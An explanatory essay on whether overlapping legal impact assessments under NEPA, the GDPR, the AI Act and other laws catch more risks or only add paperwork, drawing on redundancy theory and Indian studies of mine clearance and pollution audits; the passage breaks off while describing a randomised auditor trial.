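# Do overlapping mandatory impact assessments reduce risk or only produce paperwork?

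## What impact assessments require and how they come to overlap

An impact assessment is a structured study of an action's likely harms that a company or public body carries out before it acts. The modern form began with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 United States law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before they build, fund or approve them. Other governments quickly copied it. By 2004, when *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues) reviewed the field, more than 100 countries practised environmental impact assessment (EIA). Legislators have since applied the idea to privacy, to human rights in supply chains, to large online platforms and to artificial intelligence.

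Legislators passed these laws separately, each to address a particular harm and usually with its own regulator, so one project can fall under several at once. Overlapping assessments are two or more legally required assessments that cover the same project and partly the same facts or harms. Supporters hope that a further assessment will catch what an earlier one missed, while critics expect it to repeat the same material in a new template. To judge between them, we need to know what the laws require, which is often less than their names suggest.

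### The usual steps

Most assessments follow a sequence that EIA established. For a bypass around a town, screening first determines whether the project needs an assessment, usually by lists and thresholds. A motorway always needs one, while for a short link road it depends on the size and on what lies next to it. Scoping sets what the study will cover, such as the bats in a nearby wood, and leaves out effects that nobody expects. The report then describes the road, the present state of the land, the likely effects, the alternatives and the measures that would limit the damage. Consultation lets other authorities and the public comment on the report. A decision-maker then considers the report and decides whether the road goes ahead and on what conditions. Follow-up checks whether the predictions were right and whether the builder carried out the measures described in the report.

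A privacy impact assessment is shorter and mostly internal to the organisation proposing the project. *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a guide from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists six steps: deciding whether an assessment is necessary, describing how information will flow, identifying the risks, finding solutions, signing off, and building the solutions into the project. The organisation is responsible for all six. It has no general duty to consult the public, and the person who signs off normally works for it.

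### What each law requires

NEPA covers over 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). Agencies screen out most of them because they belong to classes of action already judged harmless. Actions whose effects may or may not be significant get a short environmental assessment, and those with significant effects get a full environmental impact statement (EIS). The statutory text, reproduced in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025), requires "a detailed statement by the responsible official" on the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harms, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The deciding agency is therefore responsible for the document, though consultants often write it. Other agencies and the public comment on it, but NEPA itself does not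 let them veto the action.

Under the EU's EIA Directive, the developer prepares the report, environmental agencies and neighbours comment, and a public authority then grants or refuses consent for the project. The authority must take the assessment into account, but the directive does not oblige it to refuse a harmful project.

US federal agencies must also complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) under the E-Government Act of 2002 before they develop or buy information technology that handles identifiable information about the public. The agency's own chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the PIA, but no outside body has to approve it. The agency publishes the PIA where practicable.

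In Europe, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The "controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must describe the processing, assess its necessity, proportionality and risks, and set out measures against those risks. It must ask its data protection officer for advice and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people affected. Under Article 36, if a high risk remains after all the safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator, which can prohibit the processing. But the controller itself judges whether a high risk remains, and if it finds its safeguards sufficient, it need not send the assessment to anyone unless the regulator asks for it. Under the 1995 directive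 that preceded the GDPR, the authorities themselves checked risky processing in advance, as Chiara and Galli note in *Normative Considerations on Impact Assessments in EU Digital Policy*.

Human rights due diligence applies to a company more than to a project. It is a continuing duty to find, prevent and report human-rights harms in the company's operations and supply chain. France's 2017 law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan", and people with a legitimate interest can ask a court to enforce it. Germany's Supply Chain Act of 2021, as enacted, requires a yearly risk analysis and lets a federal office inspect and fine companies. Norway's Transparency Act, also from 2021, unusually lets any member of the public ask a company in writing how it deals with a particular harm, and the company has to answer.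 In all three countries the company writes its own assessment, and no authority approves a supplier or a contract beforehand.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its heaviest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks related to illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and the protection of minors. Article 35 requires them to act against the risks they find. Each company pays for a yearly outside audit, and the European Commission supervises. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, interprets the two articles as letting platforms choose which risks to mitigate and how, subject to that supervision. The Commission can investigate and fine platforms, but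 they do not need its permission to launch a feature.

### A duty to study and a power to refuse

Nearly all of these requirements are procedural: they require study and disclosure of harms but do not forbid a project from going ahead. An agency that honestly reports that a railway will damage a canyon has met NEPA's requirements and may approve the railway. In May 2025, the US Supreme Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a ruling that E&E News covered in *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. The power to refuse a project comes from other statutes. The Congressional Research Service explains in *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* that finishing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies a project approval, and that separate laws generally govern permits.

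A procedural duty can still stop a project for a while if courts enforce it. Federal courts that found a serious defect in a review used to ordinarily cancel the approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* describes. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, changed this. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out the new rules. Challengers have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years. For projects whose comment period comes after the signing, they must also have raised the issue in that period. A court that finds a flaw can only send the review back to the agency, and the project may proceed in the meantime.

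David Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, thought the short deadline was less of a problem than it looks, because people who took part in a review soon know whether they want to sue. But he also argued in his memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), that the new court provisions would make what remained of NEPA unenforceable. That claim may be too strong, but it matters for reading the older research, because the studies of NEPA all date from years when a project could lose its approval over a bad document. If agencies wrote carefully mainly because they feared the courts, those findings will not carry over to the law as it now stands.

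### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who say an impact assessment "worked" may mean that a document exists, that a decision changed, or that harm fell, while those who say it failed often mean that it took money and time. These are four separate outcomes, but people arguing about assessments often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

One difficulty is that the people involved want different things. Cashmore and colleagues suggest that a local resident might judge an EIA by whether the developer redesigned or abandoned the project, a developer by the cost, the delay and whether the project got consent, and a politician by poll ratings on the environment. Researchers have mostly studied whether an assessment followed the expected procedure, which is much easier to observe than whether it achieved anything.

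An assessment changes a decision when it makes a difference to whether, where or how a project goes ahead that would not have occurred otherwise. Neither a good document nor an official's sincere belief that it was influential is enough to show this. In a British study of 40 planning decisions by Wood and Jones, summarised by Cashmore and colleagues, 35% of planning officers said that the environmental impact assessment (EIA) had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. Yet officers thought that the decision on consent would have gone the other way without the EIA in only one case, or 3%. In 47% of cases they thought it had made no difference to consent. In the remaining half they saw other benefits, such as information for setting conditions on the development. Some of those conditions may be real decision changes. A new limit on working hours, for example, counts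 if the officer would not have imposed it without the EIA, but most studies struggle to establish this.

An EIA requirement can also change a decision without leaving a report for researchers to find, as when a developer drops a scheme because it would never get through an EIA. Cashmore and colleagues cite some evidence of such deterrence but concede that it would be extremely difficult to measure.

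A changed decision does not show that harm fell. The developer may never dig the drainage pond that the permit requires, the pond may not work, or the road may be rerouted and damage the next valley instead. Cashmore and colleagues point to research in which designs changed after the report was published in half the cases, so the promised safeguards could have been meant for a design that had since been replaced. A fall in harm does not by itself show that the assessment worked, since the air beside the bypass may improve because people bought cleaner cars.

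Cost is the easiest of the four to count and perhaps the easiest to misuse, because a useful assessment and a useless one can cost the same. A two-year delay is a pure loss if nothing came of it, but may be worthwhile if planners used the time to move a road off a flood plain. A cheap, quick assessment may have been efficient, or it may have been superficial.

### Three forms of overlap

Two assessments may cover the same harm for different authorities. Several US states have their own environmental review laws, so a state agency and a federal agency can both study the damage to one wetland. Bookbinder read the October text of the permitting bill as allowing a state or tribal review to replace the federal one, without requiring that the substitute be adequate. In Europe, Palumbo finds that the DSA and the AI Act protect largely the same interests from systemic risk. Under the AI Act's recitals,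 when a platform has built a model into its service, compliance with the DSA's risk duties creates a presumption of compliance with the matching AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

Assessments of different harms may also rely on the same facts, in which case they overlap mainly in gathering and describing those facts. For example, a dam developer's measurement of the river's flow goes into the NEPA review, the consultation on threatened fish under the Endangered Species Act, and the state's certification of water quality under the Clean Water Act.

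Assessments can also cover successive stages of one project. EU law requires an environmental assessment of many regional transport plans and later an EIA of a bypass proposed in such a plan. The later study can examine details that did not exist at the planning stage, but by then it is usually too late to choose between a road and a railway.

These forms of overlap need different remedies. A shared data file would spare the dam's developer a lot of repetition, but it would not settle a disagreement between two authorities over one wetland.

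### An example: sorting benefit claims

Suppose a city in an EU country buys an AI system to sort applications for housing benefit. The system scores each claim using income, family and health records, then sends low-scoring claims to quick approval and high-scoring ones to an investigator. Suppose also that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems already apply, though they do not yet.

The city must write a DPIA. European guidelines give a rule of thumb that a DPIA is necessary when a system shows any two of a list of warning signs. This system shows at least four of the signs in the Data Protection Commission's guide: it scores people, uses sensitive data, affects vulnerable people, and relies on new technology. If the score in effect decides who gets paid, automated decision-making is a fifth sign.

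The city must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 of the AI Act, because it is a public body using a high-risk system. The FRIA covers how, how long and how often the city will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the city will do if things go wrong. Article 27 lets the city build on its DPIA where the two overlap. The city must notify a market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need its consent. According to Chiara and Galli, an earlier draft from the European Parliament would have barred the city from using the system without a plan to mitigate the risks.

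The supplier does its own assessment before either document is written. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the supplier is large enough, a due diligence law may also apply, for instance to the working conditions of the people who labelled its training data. The purchase requires no EIA, because software is not a construction project, and no DSA assessment, because the city is not a very large platform.

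Many of the same facts recur in the three main assessments:

| Fact | City's DPIA | City's FRIA | Supplier's Article 9 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Purpose of the processing | Place in the city's claims process | Intended purpose |
| Who may suffer | People whose data the city uses | Groups of claimants likely to be affected | Foreseeable users and vulnerable groups |
| How often it wrongly flags a claim, and whose | Risk to rights | Specific risk of harm | Test results and known limits |
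| Who checks the score | Safeguard | Human oversight, a required item | Oversight built into the design |
| How long the city keeps health records | Central | Marginal | Usually outside the supplier's control |

This purchase shows all three forms of overlap. Discrimination against disabled claimants belongs in both the DPIA and the FRIA, which different authorities oversee. The DPIA covers the health records because they might leak, and the FRIA covers them because they might lead to a wrongful refusal. The supplier's work and the city's work are successive stages. In practice, the DPIA and the FRIA may overlap less than the law implies. Chiara and Galli observe that the GDPR covers risks to rights in general, but widely used DPIA templates still concentrate on privacy and data security.

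The third row of the table matters most to a claimant, and for it the city depends on the supplier, which tests the system and reports the results in its instructions for use. Unless the city runs its own trial on past claims, both of its assessments will use the supplier's error rate.

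## Why a further assessment might catch more or add nothing

If the city uses the supplier's error rate in both its DPIA and its FRIA, a mistake in that figure will pass through both. But whoever writes the FRIA may also ask a question that nobody asked when writing the DPIA, such as how a wrongly flagged claimant will pay the rent while an investigator looks into the claim. Political scientists and engineers have long argued, partly using arithmetic, about when a second check is worth having.

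### The case for duplication

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for overlap in a 1969 article on duplication in government. He began with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted government to have one office for each task and no duplication. Landau thought this made government fragile. An organisation cut to the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

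The mathematics of redundancy came from John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. The solution was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority's answer (Downer, 2009, *When Failure is an Option*). Landau concluded that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, 2022, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*).

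Suppose a project has a serious flaw and one careful assessment has a 0.6 probability of finding it. If a second assessment is equally good and fully independent, the probability that both miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the probability that at least one finds it is 0.84. A third raises this to 0.94 and a fourth to 0.97. The gain from each added assessment shrinks from 24 percentage points to 10 and then 4. Even on Landau's assumptions, the case for a fifth overlapping law is much weaker than the case for a second.

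This calculation treats a flaw as found if either assessment reports it, which also makes false alarms more common. If each assessment wrongly reports a flaw in one sound project in ten, two independent assessments will together do so in almost one in five. Von Neumann's majority rule protected against this, but two assessments that disagree have no majority, so someone must decide which to believe. Downer points out that in aircraft the mechanism that chooses between backups often has no backup itself. Investigators think that in the 1989 Kegworth crash one of the plane's two engines caught fire and that a miswired warning system led the pilot to shut down the other one. An official with two conflicting assessments could similarly reject the correct one.

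### How shared errors shrink the gain

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 is only correct if a miss by one assessor makes a miss by the other no more likely. Downer's main criticism of redundancy calculations is that this is seldom true. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer and its backup, which ran the same software, shut down within milliseconds of each other. On a three-engined Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on every engine without the seals that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

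Engineers often include such shared failures through the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components together, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Applied to assessments, let m be the probability that one assessor misses a flaw, and b the share of those misses that have a common cause. Then both miss it with probability of about

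bm + ((1 − b)m)²

Here bm is the chance of a shared miss, and the squared term is the chance that both assessors miss the flaw for unrelated reasons. With m = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the sum is 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the pair finds the flaw with probability 0.76 instead of 0.84. Engineers use the approximation for parts that rarely fail, but with these numbers it is still within about one percentage point of the exact value.

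| Case | Each misses (m) | Shared misses (b) | Flaw found | Share of one's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful assessment | 0.4 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Two, independent | 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 60% |
| Two, half of misses shared | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 40% |
| Two, nearly all misses shared | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 10% |
| Two, nearly all shared, less effort | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 10% |

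All these values are illustrative. Engineers use far lower ones for hardware. The checklist in one widely used safety standard gives a b of between 0.5% and 10%, and an older checklist goes up to 30%. But there are reasons to expect a higher b for assessments. Rausand and Lundteigen list causes of components failing together, including shared design, staff, procedures and environment, and two assessments of one project can easily share several of these. Engineers also try to keep backups separate, whereas legislators often encourage reuse to save money. For example, Article 27 of the AI Act lets the city build its FRIA on its DPIA, which makes the FRIA cheaper and probably raises b.

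Hiring a separate team helps, but less than one might hope, because some flaws are hard for any assessor to find. Downer cites experiments in which backups of different design were safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent ones would have been. Some problems are hard for every design. A 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to withstand birds of under 4 pounds, whoever designed it. Suppose half of all serious flaws are easy to find, and each assessor catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and each assessor catches 30%. Each assessor still finds 60% overall, but two together find only 75%, even if they never share a document.

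A further assessment may therefore catch more by using different evidence than by having a different author. Downer gives the example of US Navy navigators, who compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks. The city's equivalent would be a trial on past claims, which would add much more than having a second team read the same supplier instructions.

### Whether assessors relax

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

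A common-mode error is a fault that disables every component at once, and each added component may cause one. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of every engine failing. Assessments rarely do damage in this way, although a reassuring report may give an official an excuse to ignore a worrying one.

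Social shirking means that people put in less effort because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but none noticed that some switches were apparently upside down. Shared error would explain the case equally well, since the reviewers may have been checking the same drawings. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Downer suggests that NASA kept launching the space shuttle with unreliable seals partly because each seal had a second one behind it. An official might approve a riskier project because two assessments have cleared it.

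Less effort raises m. If each assessor now misses half of all flaws and b is 0.9, both miss a flaw with probability 0.45 + 0.0025, so the pair finds it with probability of about 0.55. That is worse than one careful assessment. Most of the damage comes from the shared misses, however. When b is 0.9, each assessor's detection rate only has to slip from 60% to about 56% to cancel the benefit of the second assessment. When the assessments are independent, it has to fall to about 37%. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reports a similar result from a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. Common-mode errors made security worse as guards were added, while shirking mainly wasted guards and made those errors worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself but left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, though, not how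 real guards behave.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, questioned how much guards shirk when others are added. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are each 60% effective and together reach 84%, but the total falls to about 56% with five guards and to zero with six. Bunn replaced the subtraction with a 15% proportional cut, and total effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a 5% cut, it rose to nearly 100%. No public data showed which version was right.

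Bunn also described an opposite effect, in which guards who expect to be outgunned may run away but a larger force may stand and fight. A biologist inside a roads agency might similarly press an objection harder if another authority's assessment supports it. But effort can also fall without anyone shirking. Bunn notes that some plants put more guards on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours, which left them tired. A planning office that must produce two reports with the staff it had for one will have less time for each.

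### From finding a flaw to changing a decision

These figures cover only how often assessments find a flaw. Under a procedural duty, officials can read about the flaw and go ahead with the project anyway. If they act on 30% of the serious flaws reported to them, one assessment leads to a correction in 18% of flawed projects, and two independent assessments lead to one in 25%. If they acted on half of the reported flaws, a single assessment would lead to a correction in 30%. Getting officials to take one report seriously may therefore achieve more than asking for another.

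A law that only requires an organisation to study a harm may still lead it to act, by changing who works there. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* gives the example of a dam-building agency staffed by civil engineers. To study the effects on fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will take part in other discussions too. Serge Taylor found this happening at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Another assessment would extend the effect only if it required expertise that the organisation lacked. If the city gives the FRIA to its data protection officer, no new specialist joins the discussion.

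The prospect of an assessment can also improve a project before anyone writes a full report. A full EIS is slow and expensive, so an agency has a reason to reduce a project's impacts until it no longer needs one, an incentive the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen has pointed to. But according to Legal Planet, agencies may also avoid useful work that might require an EIS, such as managing forests to reduce the risk of fire.

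A published report gives residents and journalists facts that they could not easily collect themselves, and an official may prefer fixing a problem to defending it at a public meeting. The city can keep a DPIA private unless the regulator asks for it, so a DPIA creates little of this outside pressure. A second assessment that the city had to publish could therefore change a decision even if it contained nothing new.

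Finally, the organisation may fear a lawsuit. When a court could overturn a project's approval because of a bad review, agency lawyers had a reason to insist on a thorough one, and perhaps on a design that was easier to defend. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling weakened this incentive for NEPA reviews, and the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act weakened it further by letting a project proceed while the agency repairs its review. Even before these changes, the fear of a lawsuit was not certain to help the environment, because adding 50 pages about a wetland is usually cheaper than moving a road away from it.

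### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges came to accept these as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued similarly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work, and that organisations adapt by producing what auditors can check. If impact assessments work like this, a further one will produce another document and perhaps another office without changing the project. An outside audit may not change much either if the auditor depends on fees from the company it audits.

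Bond, Pope and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument in *Explaining the political nature of Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)*. They discuss a "symbolic politics" model, in which the scientific language of EIA legitimises decisions already made. In their view, vague goals let powerful groups get the decision they want and still describe the EIA as effective. That is plausible but hard to test, because they also explain apparent improvements in EIA practice as concessions that preserve the existing system, so both improvement and failure fit the theory.

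Even well-meaning staff may comply only on paper. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who get around safety rules, because they want to finish the job. A conscientious engineer with two overlapping templates may paste the same answers into both and go back to the design.

Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether people think better when they know they must justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps mainly when people learn of it before they commit themselves, and when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already taken a position tend to defend it. A developer who has bought the land and announced the opening date is therefore likely to use an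 assessment to defend the project.

The value of a further assessment also depends on who will read it. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown 1999) describes a simulated meeting in which advertising professionals discussed an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards what the people they answered to would find acceptable. This was one simulation in one industry, but it suggests that a second regulator with well-known preferences might get another tailored document, while one whose reaction is hard to predict might get more careful thought.

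### Evidence that could separate these accounts

*Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* (2019) notes that studies of NEPA rarely use theories that would predict whether and why reviews work. So few of these studies were designed to test the explanations above against each other, but some observations would help tell them apart.

The most direct test of overlap is to take the serious flaws that one assessment missed and find what share of them another caught. With the numbers in the table, that share would be 60% for independent assessments and about 10% for those that have nearly all their errors in common. A flaw that both assessments missed appears in neither report, so researchers need another source of evidence, such as later accidents. They could also plant flaws in the file of an invented project. Bunn proposed a similar test for guards, using the mock attacks that nuclear plants already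 have to undergo.

To detect shirking, researchers could compare one office's work on projects that face a single assessment with its work on similar projects that face several. If assessors put in less effort when another law also applies, they should make fewer site visits and take fewer original measurements on the projects with several assessments. The projects need to be of similar size, because large ones fall under more laws and receive more careful work.

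Symbolic compliance is hard to identify from a final report. A report that finds no serious harm may mean that the developer fixed the design early, or that the author would have found none whatever the design. Earlier drafts can help to tell these apart. After specialists raised a problem, an effective assessment should have changed the project's route, size or operation, whereas a symbolic one will have changed only the report's wording. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that changes to the project should be more common when the assessment starts before the developer has chosen a site.

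The new limits on NEPA lawsuits provide another test. If agencies improved projects mainly because they feared the courts, they should now make fewer changes in response to reviews. Agencies where specialists had real influence should make about as many changes as before.

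## Experiments and natural experiments

A planning officer who says that an EIA made no difference to a decision is guessing what would have happened without it. Researchers can instead compare assessed projects with similar ones that did not face the same requirement. The best way to form the two groups is to choose at random which projects face the requirement. Governments rarely agree to that, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a new law happens to affect some projects but not other similar ones.

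Researchers usually analyse natural experiments with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a country has always required public hearings for large quarries and now extends the requirement to small ones. The average small quarry destroyed 3 hectares of woodland before the change and 2 hectares after it. Over the same years, the average for large quarries, whose rules stayed the same, fell from 8 hectares to 7.4, perhaps because demand for stone dropped. Subtracting this 0.6-hectare fall from the 1-hectare fall at small quarries leaves 0.4 hectares that the hearings may have saved. This estimate is only right if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but not whether they would have kept doing so.

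Much of this research comes from India, where the environment ministry publishes its clearance records and satellite images show what happens at remote mines.

### Mines that shrank to avoid an assessment

From 1994, Indian mines larger than 5 hectares needed environmental clearance, based on an EIA, before they could start work. Unlike a NEPA review, clearance is a permission that the government can refuse, though it almost never does. Pande and Sudarshan (2019) found fewer than one rejection per 1,000 applications in the data they collected for *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process*.

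From 2006, the ministry required each mine to obtain its own terms of reference for the EIA, had committees of outside experts review the applications, and required a public hearing for every mine above 5 hectares. New state bodies were to take over responsibility for mines below 50 hectares. Mines under 5 hectares stayed exempt until a Supreme Court ruling in 2012.

Mining companies responded immediately. Between 2006 and 2007, the number of new leases of 5 to 15 hectares fell by 73, while the number of leases of up to 5 hectares rose by 242. If all the missing mines had been 15 hectares and their owners had split each into three, that would account for 219 of the 242 additional small leases. Pande and Sudarshan saw no change above 15 hectares, where companies would have had to split each mine into more leases to stay under the threshold.

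Balietti, Page and colleagues (2018), in *Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants*, examined how the reform affected forests. Using lease records for 2000 to 2013, they found that the average mine became smaller after the reform and that many new mines were just under 5 hectares. Districts with a higher share of these small mines lost more forest per hectare of leased land. The reform, which was meant to protect the environment, may therefore have increased deforestation.

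The bunching is hard to explain except as avoidance. The link to deforestation is less certain. Even if all three had an EIA, three small mines might clear more forest than one large mine because each needs its own access road. Small mines may also have multiplied in districts where the forest was already more at risk. If access roads caused the extra forest loss, lease splitting would still be harmful, but the loss would not show that the clearance process had been protecting the forest.

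The effect of a threshold also depends on what it measures. A US agency that wants to avoid a full EIS has to reduce its project's impacts, or at least argue that it has, whereas an Indian mining company only had to reduce the area on the lease. A second law with its own size threshold would give companies another limit to stay under, and they may be most likely to do so for the projects whose impacts they most want to hide.

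A later change in India went in the opposite direction. Most polluting firms there need a permit from a state pollution board before they set up, and the burden depends on whether the government classes their industry as Red, Orange or Green. In 2016 the government replaced a rather arbitrary classification with one based on pollution scores, which moved 26 of the 85 Red industries down to Orange. In *Environmental Permits, Regulatory Burden, and Firm Outcomes*, Kala, Haseeb and Fenske (2025) compared the reclassified industries with industries that had the same scores but had always been Orange. For example, glassmaking and reprocessing waste plastic both scored 50, but only glassmaking had been Red.

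In the industries with lighter regulation, applications rose by 30%. The firms this drew in were smaller by 28.5%, or about 5.7 workers. Permits came with fewer conditions, including fewer on where a firm could locate and how much it could pollute. Decisions took as long as before and fees fell only negligibly, so neither seems to explain the extra applications. The heavier regulatory category had apparently kept firms out through the permit conditions themselves or through other features, such as more frequent inspections and renewals.

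This is a real change in decisions, and it supports the idea that a requirement can stop projects before anyone writes a report. But a permit system does much more than require a study. Kala and colleagues also measured firms but not pollution, so the missing firms could have been polluters that the rules rightly kept out, or harmless small workshops put off by the paperwork.

Approval rates would not have shown this effect, because they only count projects that someone proposes. They can also mislead when the number of applications changes. *Decentralising the Development-Conservation Trade-off* (Chiplunkar and Das, 2025) found that when India moved decisions on clearing forest land from the central government to the states, the states received many more applications, though each was less likely to succeed. For example, an authority that approves 80 of 100 applications would look more lenient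 than one that approves 105 of 150, but it approves fewer projects.

### Adding a public hearing

The 2006 reform changed so much at once that a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of its parts. To study the public hearing, Pande and Sudarshan compared mines of 5 to 25 hectares, which had to hold a hearing only from September 2006, with mines of 25 to 50 hectares, which already had to hold one. The reform otherwise treated both groups alike, so if hearings matter, the smaller mines should have changed more. The study is unusually relevant to overlap because it tests the effect of adding one more step to an assessment that the company had to do anyway.

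This step had substantial formal requirements. The company had to supply its draft EIA to several authorities, with a summary in English and the local language. The pollution board advertised the hearing 30 days ahead, a senior district official presided, and anyone present could speak. The company then had to address every concern raised there in its final report.

Pande and Sudarshan found no significant effect on how long clearance took or on the mine costs companies reported. They also found no significant effect on air pollution, river pollution or vegetation around the mines, or on whether companies cleared the site before they had permission.

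This is only weak evidence that hearings have no effect. The comparison covers only 134 mines (68 below 25 hectares and 66 above) because mines of this size disappeared from the central records once their state set up its own clearance body. If hearings changed clearance times by 20%, a study this small would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The best estimate is that hearings made clearance about 30% slower, but the margin of error runs from about 12% faster to more than 90% slower.

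The problem is worse for vegetation. The satellite index runs from 0 for bare ground to 1, and opening a mine lowers the typical reading by about 0.02. The standard error on the estimated effect of hearings is also about 0.02, so even if hearings had prevented all of that loss, the result would probably not have been statistically significant.

Some of the measurements would have missed an effect at any sample size. The records count time only from when the company submits its EIA to the ministry, so they leave out the hearing, which happens earlier. Companies reported their own costs, often as round numbers such as 50 million rupees. The nearest river monitor could be far from the mine and downstream of other mines. Companies may also have chosen their mine's size with the rules in mind, which Pande and Sudarshan think would tend to hide a real effect. They repeated the analysis on mines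 of 15 to 35 hectares, away from the bunching at 5 hectares, and still found no effect. A hearing could also have won villagers jobs or a health centre, which satellite data would not show.

The hearings may also have been poor. In one coal case from 2011, India's environmental tribunal found that the official had resumed a disrupted hearing with only a few of the company's supporters present. It called the event "a mockery of public hearing" and cancelled the clearance. The expert committee's minutes typically record only that members discussed the issues raised at the hearing. The study therefore cannot show whether the requirement was useless, whether companies evaded it, or whether it was useful but had an effect too small to detect in 134 mines.

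The same data show larger changes over time, none of which Pande and Sudarshan attribute to the reform. Mines that applied after September 2006 got clearance about 31% faster. They were also 19 percentage points more likely to have cleared forest illegally before the year of their clearance, and one measure of river pollution near them rose less than before. But these changes appeared on both sides of the 25-hectare line, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Mineral prices may have changed in the same years, or the mix of applicants may have, particularly since some companies had just avoided the process by splitting their leases.

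Of the 318 mines where satellite data showed a definite date for vegetation loss, about 38% had cleared land before the year they received clearance. A company that has already cleared a site will not use its EIA to choose a different one.

### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

The company that wants to build usually hires and pays the consultants who write its EIA. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from yearly pollution audits, a related kind of document. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must hire a private firm to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, run with the regulator.

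To check the ordinary audits, independent engineering colleges went back to some of the plants and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Many auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while doing one properly cost an estimated 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

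For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed the arrangement:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

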